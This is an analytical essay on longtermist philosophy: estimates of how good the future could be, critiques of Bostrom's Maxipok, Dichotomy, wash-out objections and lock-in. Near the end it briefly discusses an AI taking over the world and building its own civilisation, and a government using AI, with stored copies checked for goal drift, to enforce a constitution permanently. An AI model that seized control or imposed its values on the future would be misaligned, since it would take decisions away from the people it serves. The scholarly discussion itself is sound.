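People might produce some valuable things as by-products of other aims. Almost any ambitious project needs knowledge and engineering, and if those are valuable in themselves, most futures will contain a lot of value. But people tend to produce less of something as a by-product than when they aim at it, just as someone who reads to be well informed ends up with fewer books than someone who wants to own as many as possible. By-products could therefore make the future very good in absolute terms and still leave it far below the best.

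### How MacAskill's estimate changed

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put F at less than 1%. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% after hearing some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after studying them more closely. The possibility of trade seems to have raised his estimate the most. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, he calls partial convergence combined with trade the most likely way to get close to eutopia. His main reasons for not going higher are rival linear preferences, threats and the concentration of power.

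With an 80% chance of survival, an F of 1% makes the flourishing problem 396 times as large as the survival problem. At 5% the ratio is 76, and at 10% it is 36. So the revision greatly weakened MacAskill's case for quality without reversing it.

He gives no calculation for the new figure, and the guesses behind the bodhisattva model range so widely that they could support almost any value of F. He also leaves out futures with astronomical suffering, an omission he calls "a big caveat". A 5% chance of a future worth −1 would lower F from 7.5% to about 2%.

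### Which scenarios carry the most weight

Pessimism about convergence might seem to favour a selfish strategy. If nobody else will ever share your values, you can improve the future by your own lights only by gaining as much power as possible. Forethought compares three possibilities:

- **No convergence.** Even in good conditions, people with different starting preferences hardly ever come to agree.
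- **Human convergence.** Humans mostly come to agree with one another, but aliens and AIs don't agree with them.
- **Broad convergence.** A fairly large share of humans, aliens and AIs come to agree.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence among humans alone, which many people assume, is less plausible than the other two possibilities. Shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same narrow target. Something about the world itself, such as better arguments for the right view, would have to do that, and it would probably affect other kinds of minds too.

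Suppose there is no convergence and you hold a billionth of the world's power. Allowing for luck and trade, the future might achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you controlled everything. If you spent your life gaining power and ended up with a hundred times as much, you would raise that fraction to a millionth.

If there is broad convergence, with S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, gaining a millionth would require raising the chance of survival by 0.00001, or F by about 0.00000125. MacAskill thinks a person who devotes their life to either can do better than that. This is at least believable. If 10,000 people together cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, each contributes 0.00001 on average.

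The comparison depends on how likely the two scenarios are. If no convergence is ten times as probable as broad convergence, work on survival or quality has to achieve ten times as much to be worth choosing. The comparison also assumes that a best feasible future matters equally in both scenarios. MacAskill thinks broad convergence deserves more weight here, because he expects that without it, his own considered preferences would be closer to common sense and less concerned with distant galaxies. He regards this reason as much more debatable.

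Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that the argument fails for people who are already extremely powerful. A ruler who doubled a 1% share of the world's power would gain at least 0.01 without convergence. The ruler would have to raise the chance of survival by ten percentage points, or F by 1.25, to gain as much under broad convergence. The case against such a person seizing more power must rest on other grounds, such as the rights of the people they would rule.

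## Whether reducing existential risk is enough on its own

Even if F is only 5% or 10%, it doesn't follow that anyone should work on raising it, because the only way to improve the long-term future may be to prevent the disasters that would ruin it. The best-known expression of this view is Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, which is that people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", by which he meant any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

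In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue that focusing only on reducing existential risk is a poor rule, even for a committed longtermist, because it ignores other ways of improving the future that may be just as valuable.

### Two ways for an action to do good

They compare an action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which someone simply wastes the time or money available. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if we avoid it. If a future after a catastrophe is worth 0, the action changes expected value by

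*P*<sub>x</sub>*K*<sub>x</sub> − *P*<sub>b</sub>*K*<sub>b</sub> = (*P*<sub>x</sub> − *P*<sub>b</sub>)*K*<sub>b</sub> + *P*<sub>x</sub>(*K*<sub>x</sub> − *K*<sub>b</sub>).

Forethought calls the first term on the right the action's *existential impact*, the gain from making a catastrophe less likely. The second term is the *trajectory impact*, the gain from making the future better if no catastrophe happens.

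*P* and *K* resemble *S* and *F*, and the formula gives similar results. Raising the chance of survival from 0.8 to 1 and the quality of the future from 0.1 to 1 has an existential impact of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and a trajectory impact of 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. The trajectory impact includes the 0.18 that comes only from solving both problems, so this method slightly favours work on quality.

The formula also leaves out any change in how bad a catastrophe would be. If the expected value of a future after a catastrophe is *L* instead of 0, the formula gains a third term, (1 − *P*<sub>x</sub>)(*L*<sub>x</sub> − *L*<sub>b</sub>), and *K*<sub>b</sub> in the first term becomes *K*<sub>b</sub> − *L*<sub>b</sub>. Making a permanent tyranny less cruel would count under the third term. For someone who worries most about astronomical suffering, that term could matter more than the other two.

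MacAskill and Assadi use the formula on a case they call Strong World Government. Advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the power to kill everyone on Earth. If governments form a strong world government, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0. But the new government would permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. If the future without a world government is worth 1 as long as we survive, the change in expected value is

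(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

Under maxipok, only the chance of avoiding catastrophe matters, so the world government is the recommended choice. But it would be an improvement only if it removed a risk greater than 5%.

Maxipok goes wrong in this example only because the loss is certain and moderate. The rule treats losing a small part of the future's value as no loss. Suppose instead that the world government has a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny with no value, and otherwise leaves the future's value intact. The expected value is still 0.95, but the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe falls from 0.99 to 0.95, so Maxipok correctly rejects the plan.

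### A rule of thumb or a claim about the best actions

Forethought makes Maxipok precise by restating it as the claim that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best on overall impact is also close to near-best on existential impact. For example, an action that achieves at least 90% of the greatest possible overall impact would have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

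This claim differs from the original advice more than it may seem. The table shows two invented decisions, each between two actions.

| Decision | Action | Existential impact | Trajectory impact | Overall impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 1 | B | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| 2 | C | 0.010 | −0.050 | −0.040 |
| 2 | D | 0.0095 | 0 | 0.0095 |

In decision 1, the exact claim is false because B is the best action overall but has only half of A's existential impact. Still, someone who follows Maxipok chooses A and loses only 9% of the possible gain. In decision 2, the claim is true because D is the only good option and has 95% of C's existential impact, but someone who follows Maxipok chooses C and does harm. For people deciding whether to use the rule, it is therefore more useful to know how much they would lose by following it than whether the exact claim is true.

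A commenter on Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the longer essay, objected that Bostrom offered Maxipok as at best a rule of thumb. The commenter argued that a rule of thumb isn't true or false, but gives good answers more or less often than other rules. The commenter wanted practical guidance for finding better actions, not only an argument that some exist.

This is a fair criticism of the exact version, but it doesn't answer the Strong World Government case, in which following the original rule would be harmful. It does mean that one such case can't settle the matter, because Maxipok could still be a good rule if these cases were rare. Whether they are rare depends on how the value of likely futures varies.

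### Why all-or-nothing futures would rescue the rule

Bostrom defended his emphasis on catastrophe in a 2013 exchange with Beckstead, who had argued that other trajectory changes might matter as much. One such change would be a future society adopting a constitution that unfairly favours some groups and requires a very large majority to amend. If reformers never win that majority, the future will be somewhat worse than it could have been, though far from ruined.

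Bostrom replied that we can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until it becomes "do what is best", which gives no guidance. He mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations "would over time asymptote to the optimal track" as support for dividing likely futures into very good and very bad ones. But he accepted that some factors, such as the world's values and its capacity to coordinate, might vary by degrees and affect the long-term outcome by degrees. His position was therefore milder than the one his critics later formulated.

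Forethought calls the strong form of this view Dichotomy. It is the view that possible futures fall into two clusters, one with value near zero and one with high value. There is little probability in between, and nothing we do can move a future outside both clusters. Suppose also that we can change the probability of the low cluster, and that differences in value within each cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the clusters. Then almost all the good an action can do comes from its effect on existential risk, and Maxipok follows.

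MacAskill and Assadi describe these extra assumptions as fairly innocuous, but the one about tiny differences is demanding. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.8 and every good future is worth between 0.95 and 1. Raising the average good future from 0.95 to 0.96 gains 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, while cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point gains 0.0095. These gains are similar even though the clusters are far apart. The 5% loss in Strong World Government would also fit inside the high cluster. Maxipok is a safe rule only if the differences we can affect within that cluster are small compared with the changes in risk we can bring about, which are usually small too.

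However, Dichotomy doesn't require the high cluster to be near the best feasible future. If every surviving civilisation were bound to end up at 0.1, F would be only 0.1, but the only way to improve the long-term future would be to make survival more likely. A low F therefore counts against Maxipok only if we can change it.

### Convergence and limits on value

If nearly all good civilisations approached the optimal track, that would support Dichotomy. Forethought compares this idea to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough while others escape. Similarly, any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of what is possible might go on to achieve 90%.

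The doubts about moral convergence count even more against Dichotomy, because it does not allow for partial success. A single immortal dictator would be enough to undermine it, since he could create a future of almost any quality. Cultural evolution could also push every civilisation towards the same form, which need not be good, but MacAskill and Assadi doubt the pressure would be that strong, because future people could understand it and agree to resist it.

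An upper limit on value could also produce two clusters, if most surviving civilisations came close to it. The limit would have to fall within a narrow range, low enough for most futures to approach it but high enough that the world isn't already close to it. If the world were already close, survival could add little more value.

Harms then spoil the picture, because badness seems to have no matching limit. Forethought imagines that the whole solar system is going to support an enormous number of beings in excruciating pain. A decision-maker can leave this future alone or create a technology with two possible effects. It will either make the future ten times as large or bring civilisation to a painless end before the suffering starts. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, the technology is worth creating only if the chance of the painless end is above 90%. (Forethought's text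 has the technology worth creating when that chance is below 10%, which reverses the two outcomes.)

Many people would want at least that much assurance, which suggests that such a future keeps getting worse as it gets larger. Bad futures would then range in value from slightly below zero to vastly below it. Making some of them less terrible could be the most valuable thing anyone does, even if none of them becomes good.

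One reader thought futures with so much misery were very unlikely, except where someone creates suffering as a threat, because people who find their lives unbearable could end them. This argument is somewhat reassuring about free adults in a rich society, but much less so about animals or digital minds, whose owners might not give them that choice.

### How far the best uses of resources exceed the rest

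Dichotomy could hold without convergence or limits if the best use of resources were vastly better than any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi call this best use "valorium". If hedonism is true, valorium might be whatever physical system produces the most pleasure per joule. A civilisation that produced anything else would achieve almost nothing compared with one that produced valorium everywhere.

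Forethought defines this claim, which it calls the Extremity of the Best, in terms of efficiency, meaning the value that a use of resources produces per unit. The definition starts from the probability distribution over how efficiently people will use resources in the future, given our present evidence and assuming no extinction soon. It then compares two groups of uses:

- *Ordinary uses* have positive value but are less than 90% as efficient as the use at the 99.9th percentile.
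- *Best uses* are at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient use in the distribution.

The claim is that the average efficiency of ordinary uses is less than a thousandth of the average efficiency of best uses.

Because the definition uses an average, a few fairly good uses can make the claim false. Suppose 1% of resources go to valorium, which has an efficiency of 1. Among the ordinary uses, 99% have an efficiency of 0.0001 and 1% have an efficiency of 0.2. The average efficiency of ordinary uses is then about 0.0021, so the claim is false, even though 99% of them are ten thousand times less efficient than valorium.

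One argument for the claim fails because it is based on possible uses of resources rather than likely ones. Almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, so the best is far better than nearly all the others. But people will choose among only a tiny fraction of those arrangements. General Motors makes working cars, for example, even though almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car.

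MacAskill and Assadi think the distribution is likely to have three features. Some uses have negative value because they create suffering. If value depends on computation, efficiency has an upper limit, since physics limits how much computation a given amount of energy can support. And there should be some extra probability at the very top and the very bottom, because a few people may try to maximize good and even fewer may try to maximize harm.

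A distribution of efficiency can have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, and still not meet the thousandfold definition. Suppose that there are no harmful uses, that the natural logarithm of efficiency follows a bell curve, and that physical limits cut off the curve at its 99.99th percentile. If the standard deviation of the logarithm is 1, the best uses are about 24 times as efficient as ordinary ones. If it is 2, they are about 260 times as efficient, and if it is 3, about 1,400 times. Only the last case meets the definition, and nobody knows the true spread even roughly.

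Some people's reports of their own lives suggest that the best experiences are far better than ordinary ones. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. The novelist Fyodor Dostoevsky said that a person might give ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy. If five seconds of that bliss were literally worth ten years of ordinary life, each second of it would be about 60 million times as good as an ordinary second.

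In one preliminary survey, people compared the most intense experience of their lives with the second most intense. More than half said that the first was at least twice as intense, and many gave much higher ratios. These answers fit a heavy-tailed distribution of intensity, but it would take about ten doublings to reach a ratio of a thousand. People may also use "twice as intense" loosely.

Research on the senses gives some evidence against a wide spread. According to the Weber-Fechner law, the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount to the sensation. Our perception of light, sound and weight roughly follows this law, and some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings do too. If so, even an enormous increase in whatever causes a pleasure would increase the pleasure only moderately.

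The law may hold within one kind of experience but be of little use for comparing different kinds. In Forethought's example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one newborn, while holding any newborn may be many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream. The law also describes how existing nervous systems respond to stimuli, and a civilisation that designed new minds would not have to rely on those systems.

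MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to compare a guarantee of ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives with two alternatives:

- The first is a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and a 99.9% chance of ten years that are neutral overall, no better or worse than being unconscious.
- The other is three days of the best possible experience, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years.

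Most people would probably prefer the guarantee, or at least be unsure. Unless they are simply avoiding risk, preferring it to the gamble implies that the best possible experience is less than 1,000 times as good as the best human experiences. The version with three days involves no risk. Three days is about 1/1,200 of ten years, so preferring the guarantee in that version implies a ratio below about 1,200.

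These choices are weaker evidence against the claim than they look. They compare the best possible experience with the *peak* of a human life, while the definition compares the best uses with the average ordinary use. If the average ordinary use were a hundredth as good as a human peak, valorium would need to be ten times as good as that peak to reach a factor of a thousand. Efficiency also depends on how many minds a unit of energy can support. A mind that was as happy as a happy human but ran on a thousandth of the energy would be a thousand times as efficient.

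Evolution gives another reason not to rely on human experience. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes by dying, but nothing can improve those chances by a comparable amount so quickly. This may explain why terrible pain is so much easier to cause in humans than intense joy. Minds with a different origin might be capable of joys at least as intense as our worst pains.

On views other than hedonism, it is hard even to know what evidence to look for. Suppose wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, and somebody creates a being that wants a wonderful life far more strongly than any human wants anything. It is unclear whether that being would gain far more from such a life than we would, or whether we gain less from ours than we thought. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, it is also unclear whether the deepest possible appreciation of the most beautiful possible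 object is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the whole claim, which seems right, and they think it would give Dichotomy little support even if it were true.

### Dividing the universe

Their main reason is that different groups may divide the available resources. Suppose valorium is thousands of times better than anything else, and people who want to produce it control 30% of the reachable galaxies. The future then achieves about 30% of its possible value, as long as the others don't create terrible things. That share could be anything from 0 to 100%, and so could the percentage of possible value the future achieves. The same happens on a smaller scale when one person divides a fortune between private pleasures and the best causes.

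This also creates a way to improve the future without preventing a catastrophe. If better moral views have slightly more support when people divide up outer space, the groups that hold them may get a slightly larger share. Raising that share from 30% to 31% would be worth about as much as a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of a perfect future, but failing to gain that extra point would not be a "drastic" loss of potential.

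One reader objected that dividing resources among a very large number of groups would *support* Dichotomy, because differences between groups would average out. The objection is statistically correct. If each group independently has a 10% chance of producing valorium, all groups have equal resources, and everything else is nearly worthless, then surviving futures achieve 10% of their possible value on average. The standard deviation is about 9.5 percentage points with ten groups, so futures differ greatly, but only 0.3 percentage points with 10,000 groups, so nearly all surviving futures achieve very close to 10%.

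But this defends Maxipok only if nothing we do can change the 10% chance. If better education or public debate before settlement raised it to 11%, the whole cluster would move from 0.1 to 0.11, making every surviving future a tenth better. In the formula *S* × *F*, that is worth as much as raising the chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.88. The reader did suggest that the average would be hard to influence, but that is a claim about what people can achieve, and it can't be established from the shape of the distribution.

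### Being unsure whether futures are all-or-nothing

MacAskill and Assadi's other general argument is that we should be very unsure whether Dichotomy is true, and that this uncertainty itself counts against it. Suppose someone gives equal credence to a theory on which half of all futures are worth 0 and half are worth 1, and to another on which values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging the two puts 40% of the probability between 0.1 and 0.9, where the first theory puts none.

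They recognise that this conclusion is premature, because the theories may disagree about how much is at stake. If the best future on the all-or-nothing theory is worth 1,000 times as much as the best future on the other theory, all the evenly spread futures fall in the bottom thousandth of a common scale. On that scale, 75% of futures are close to zero and 25% are at the top, so Dichotomy is again true in practice.

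Is there any reason to think that the best futures are better if Dichotomy is true? Forethought considers this for each of the three supports:

- **Convergence.** Someone may think that if civilisations don't converge, there are no moral facts, and that less is then at stake. But civilisations could fail to converge even if there are moral facts, for example because people bind themselves in advance to ignore moral arguments. Nor do all antirealists think that less would be at stake.
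- **A limit on value.** None of the usual ways of comparing theories makes the best future better on a theory with a low limit than on one without a limit. Some make it equally good and the others make it worse.
- **The Extremity of the Best.** Some methods do make the best future far better if this claim is true. Suppose the theories agree on how bad it is to stub a toe. A best future is then worth many more stubbed toes if valorium is a thousand times better than ordinary uses than if it is only ten times better.

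MacAskill and Assadi resist this last argument because it seems to lead to fanaticism. Someone might give 90% credence to the best uses being ten times as good as the rest, 9% to their being 1,000 times as good, and 0.9% to their being 100,000 times as good. These possibilities contribute 9, 90 and 900 to the expected value of the best uses. If each further possibility is a hundred times more extreme than the one before but only ten times less likely, the total grows without limit, as in the St Petersburg game. They conclude that methods of comparison that produce this result give too much weight to extreme possibilities.

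That may be right, but it creates a problem for the wider case for flourishing. Forethought's argument for giving fussy theories more weight than their probability also relied on the claim that they have more at stake. Anyone who rejects the comparison of stakes as support for Dichotomy should also be wary of using it to support a low F. The argument from uncertainty is therefore less secure than the argument from divided resources, which holds even for someone certain that valorium exists.

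### When a mediocre future counts as a catastrophe

Defenders of Maxipok can reply more simply that Bostrom's definition, taken literally, counts permanently settling at a tenth of what was possible as an existential catastrophe, so Maxipok already recommends trying to prevent it.

The strength of this reply depends on what an existential catastrophe takes away. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) compares several definitions. Many writers speak of a loss of "potential", which could mean the value of the best future still possible. Greaves rejects this reading using the example of a worldwide dictatorship that has a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is still open, so humanity's potential in this sense has not fallen, yet the dictatorship is clearly the kind of disaster the term should cover.

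Greaves prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently removes a large share of the *expected* value of humanity's future, measured from a baseline of immediate, painless extinction. "Large" is deliberately vague. It might mean 90%, but Greaves also considers 50% reasonable.

Suppose the expected value of the future is now 0.1 on the scale from extinction to a best feasible future. The table shows what civilisation would lose by settling permanently at different levels.

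| Value of the permanent future | Loss compared with a best feasible future | Loss compared with the present expected value | Does civilisation survive, as Forethought defines it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 99.95% | 99.5% | No |
| 0.005 | 99.5% | 95% | Yes |
| 0.05 | 95% | 50% | Yes |
| 0.1 | 90% | None | Yes |
| 0.5 | 50% | None; the value is five times higher | Yes |

Settling at 0.1 counts as a catastrophe if we compare it with a best feasible future, because it loses 90% of what was possible, but not on Greaves's definition, because it is exactly as good as we should have expected. Settling at 0.5 would be five times as good as expected. Greaves discusses the term "existential eucatastrophe", which Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested for an event that at least doubles the expected value of the future. Helping civilisation reach 0.5 might then count as working towards a eucatastrophe,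 though few people would describe it as reducing existential risk.

Part of the disagreement is therefore only about definitions. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a future worth nothing, a 72% chance of one worth 0.01 and an 8% chance of one worth 1. Existential risk is 20% if only the worthless futures count as catastrophes, but 92% if every future worth less than 0.1 does. Raising the chance of the best future from 8% to 9%, at the expense of futures worth 0.01, raises expected value by 0.0099 under either definition. The whole gain is trajectory impact under the narrow definition, but comes from reducing existential risk under the broad one.

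Someone who adopts the broad definition can keep Maxipok, but can't combine it with estimates of existential risk that people made with extinction and tyranny in mind, because most of the 92% in this example has nothing to do with either. The broad definition also doesn't help with Strong World Government, since losing 5% of the future's value isn't an existential catastrophe on any of these definitions.

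Words can affect what people work on, though. *Against Maxipok* describes an existential catastrophe as roughly as bad as extinction, and people who think of it that way are unlikely to look for one in a law about the ownership of digital minds. The forum post *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues that ideas that began as heuristics became fixed in the vocabulary and now distract people from comparing expected values.

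The rest of the disagreement is about facts. The commenter who defended Maxipok as a rule of thumb suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy. In this version, most changes that could become permanent, have predictable effects and move us away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it would otherwise have been, which would make them existential catastrophes. The commenter allowed for exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses it well and one that doesn't, but thought Maxipok could still guide many choices.

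The model that multiplies five scores gives a rough idea of when this would be true. Suppose a civilisation that kept its options open would eventually get a perfect score on every factor. If it instead permanently fixes one factor at a random score between 0 and 1 and gets the others right, the future has a 10% chance of losing more than 90% of its value. If it fixes all five at random, that chance rises to about 92%.

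The commenter's claim is therefore plausible for events that settle nearly everything at once, such as one person or one AI imposing its values on the whole future. It is less plausible for a single space treaty or law on digital minds, unless a mistake there would ruin everything else. If most permanent changes are this limited, people who look only for catastrophes will overlook many of them.

Even then, avoiding catastrophe has the advantage of being easier to agree on. As another reader pointed out, the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or procedures should shape its future. *Beyond Maxipok*, an earlier post, proposes putting the world in a position to begin a good process of reflection without yet committing it to a particular version, which may be an easier aim to share. The post presents this as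 a complement to Maxipok, since avoiding existential risk is necessary but not sufficient for a good outcome. In his reply to Beckstead, Bostrom had similarly suggested that people with different priorities might all work towards a civilisation that could be trusted to settle moral questions well and to find acceptable compromises where it couldn't.

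## Whether improvements made now would last

Most reforms, unlike extinction, are not permanent. A parliament can repeal a good law after a few years, and if the law had never passed, a later parliament might have passed it anyway. For reasons like these, critics of longtermism often say that the effects of our actions "wash out" over long periods. If survival is the only exception, we could do nothing useful about F even if it were very low.

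### The wash-out objection

Tarsney (2022), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, lists four conditions that a plan to improve the distant future has to meet. The state it aims for must be much better than the alternative, and we must be able to make that state more likely. The better state must then last. The worse state must also last if we do nothing. For example, a campaign that wins some group the vote does little for the distant future if the group would otherwise have won it 20 years later.

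Tarsney combines the last two conditions in one number, *r*, the yearly rate of events that cancel the difference a plan has made. For work on survival, such an event could be a later extinction, or the appearance of another intelligent species that would have taken our place had we died out. The chance that the difference lasts *t* years is *e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>, and on average it lasts 1/*r* years.

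His example compares two ways to spend $1 million. Health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on extinction risk would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 × 10<sup>−14</sup>, a deliberately pessimistic figure. The table gives the value of the work on extinction risk as a multiple of that of the health programmes. The last column is for a future in which humanity begins to settle other stars a thousand years from now and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light.

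| Yearly rate of cancelling events | Average time the difference lasts | Value if humanity stays on Earth | Value if humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million years | 1.2 | 4.4 trillion |

The last column climbs so steeply because the number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time. If yearly value is proportional to *t*<sup>3</sup>, the expected total before a cancelling event is proportional to

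∫ *t*<sup>3</sup>*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup> d*t* = 6/*r*<sup>4</sup>.

A difference that is ten times as fragile is therefore worth a tenth as much on Earth, but only a ten-thousandth as much in an expanding civilisation. Tarsney suggests that reforms of institutions and values are probably more fragile than survival, because they are easier to undo and easier to achieve later.

That could cancel the advantage of work on quality. When S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, the flourishing problem is 36 times as large as the survival problem. In a civilisation of constant size, the advantage disappears if improvements in quality are 36 times as fragile as survival. If the civilisation's value grows with the cube of time, the advantage disappears when they are only about 2.4 times as fragile, since 2.4 is roughly the fourth root of 36.

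But nobody knows *r*, so it is better to consider a range of values than a single guess. If an improvement has a 5% chance of lasting as long as survival would and otherwise fades quickly, it keeps about 5% of its value, and 5% of 36 is still 1.8. Tarsney defends longtermism with similar reasoning. On his figures, even someone who sees only a one-in-a-million chance that humanity will both settle the stars and have a rate of cancelling events of one in a million or less should value the work on extinction risk at about 47 times the health programmes. He worries that this is fanatical, because so much depends on a tiny probability. A 5% chance is too large to raise that worry, so the case for quality depends on whether the chance of an improvement lasting is anywhere near that high.

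There is little historical evidence that improvements made now would last. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad cites economists' research on the lasting effects of past events. They found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas of Japan and Vietnam half a century after the American bombing. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Some effects may have lasted longer, such as those of the plough on the division of labour between men and women, or of the slave trade on trust in parts of Africa. But other researchers dispute many of these findings, and most of the events also had enormous effects at the time.

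Even when an effect lasts, we may not know whether it is good. The Roman sack of Carthage changed the course of Western civilisation, but Thorstad doubts that anyone can say, even now, whether the change was for the better. Suppose an action has a 55% chance of improving the future by some amount and a 45% chance of making it worse by the same amount. Its expected value is a tenth of what it would be if the improvement were certain.

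We may also be unable to find the actions that would help most. Thorstad imagines that treating 17 children for blindness on particular days would change history for the better, but no donor could identify those children.

Thorstad thinks asteroid detection largely avoids these problems, because astronomers can predict orbits far ahead and extinction would be permanent. An American programme spent $70 million to find about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. An asteroid that size hits Earth about once in 6,000 centuries, and Thorstad assumes that an undetected impact would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. If the future would otherwise contain 10<sup>13</sup> lives, a century of protection costs about $42,000 for each life saved in expectation. The paper's figure of $7 seems to leave out the rarity of impacts. With Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup>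 lives, the cost falls to $42.

Much other work on existential risk looks less secure. Thorstad points out that donors who wanted safer AI gave at least $30 million to OpenAI, and may have helped to fund a company that builds dangerous systems. His argument therefore favours work on a few well-understood dangers over most other work on either survival or quality, but it doesn't favour survival over quality in general.

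MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that an AI that took over the world would probably build a civilisation of its own, so anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad for the distant future must believe that this civilisation would be worse than ours. He sees no strong reason to make that judgement while refusing to judge whether a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China. Extinction raises the same difficulty if another species or aliens might replace us. If each has an independent 50% chance of doing so, and either would do as well as we would, preventing extinction is worth 75% less than if nobody came after us.

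This is a good reply to people who worry about AI takeover but call every other long-term judgement hopeless. It doesn't make those other judgements any easier, though. A world run by an AI with alien goals may differ from ours so much that we can tell which is better, while two human governments may be too similar for us to tell.

### Lasting changes as changes to a curve

We can see how much depends on permanence by using Ord's model, which treats the value of the future as the area under a curve of value over time. An action can move the curve to the left (an advancement), squeeze it sideways (a speed-up), move it up (a gain) or stretch it upwards (an enhancement).

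Suppose civilisation will last another million years, and its value per year will rise steadily from 1 now to 99 at the end. The average is 50 and the total is 50 million. In the formulas below, *T* is the length of the future, *δ* is the distance an action moves the curve of value over time, and *γ* is the factor by which an action squeezes or stretches that curve.

| Change | Effect on the curve | Added value | In the example |
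|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year, same end date | Moves left | (*v*<sub>end</sub> − *v*<sub>now</sub>)*δ* | 98 |
| Advancement of one year, earlier end | Moves left and stops a year sooner | −*v*<sub>now</sub>*δ* | −1 |
| Speed-up of 1%, same end date | Squeezes sideways and continues to the old end date | (*v*<sub>end</sub> − *v*<sub>average</sub>)(1 − 1/*γ*)*T* | About 485,000 |
| Speed-up of 1%, earlier end | Squeezes sideways and stops sooner | −*v*<sub>average</sub>(1 − 1/*γ*)*T* | About −495,000 |
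| Gain of 1 per year | Moves up | *δT* | 1,000,000 |
| Enhancement of 1% | Stretches upwards | (*γ* − 1)*v*<sub>average</sub>*T* | 500,000 |

The value of faster progress depends heavily on what determines when civilisation ends. If the Sun or an asteroid will end it on a fixed date, faster progress means more time at the highest level of development. But if a dangerous invention will end it, faster progress may bring that invention forward, so that people pass through the same history in less time. Even with a fixed end date, the value of bringing all progress forward by a year doesn't grow with the length of the future, so it compares poorly with reducing existential risk unless some kinds of progress move forward more than others.

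An enhancement is the closest match to work on quality. A 1% enhancement is worth as much as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 80.8%. Ord objects that most apparent enhancements would have happened anyway. People invented agriculture independently in at least five places, so whoever did it first probably only advanced its arrival. If others would have made the 1% enhancement in the example a century later, making it now adds about 1 unit instead of 500,000.

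Reducing existential risk passes this test more easily, because an existential catastrophe is by definition a permanent loss. Ord thinks an enhancement is most likely to pass if it improves humanity's guiding values shortly before something locks them in permanently.

### How the future could become fixed

Writers on the subject call this lock-in. Forethought adopts a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who say that a feature of civilisation is locked in at a certain time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and far fewer possibilities remain likely afterwards. Society can keep changing after lock-in. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might change many times, but the distant future could still depend on which country had won.

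*Here Are The Pathways*, a post by a founder of the group Formation Research, uses the word more loosely, for a feature of the world, usually a bad one, that stays stable for centuries, millennia or longer. A 500-year tyranny would meet that definition but would take up only one two-millionth of a billion-year future. To matter in the comparison with extinction, a change has to last for a substantial part of civilisation's lifespan.

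So little has lasted very long that there is reason to doubt improvements made now would. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it comes to rest. The comparison shows only that constant change can end, so his argument depends on why things changed in the past. Rulers have died without being able to choose their successors' values or build institutions that reliably carried out their wishes, and inventions, natural disasters, rebels and foreign rivals have upset their plans. He thinks advanced AI could remove most of these obstacles.

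Following Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, MacAskill describes how a world government could use AI to preserve a constitution for ever. It might train an AI to understand the constitution and have the goal of enforcing it, then put that AI in charge of police and military machines. The government would store copies of the original AI in several places. As the working AIs learned and changed, it would reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. Two countries could enforce a permanent treaty in a similar way, if each could verify that the other's AIs and robots were loyal to the treaty.

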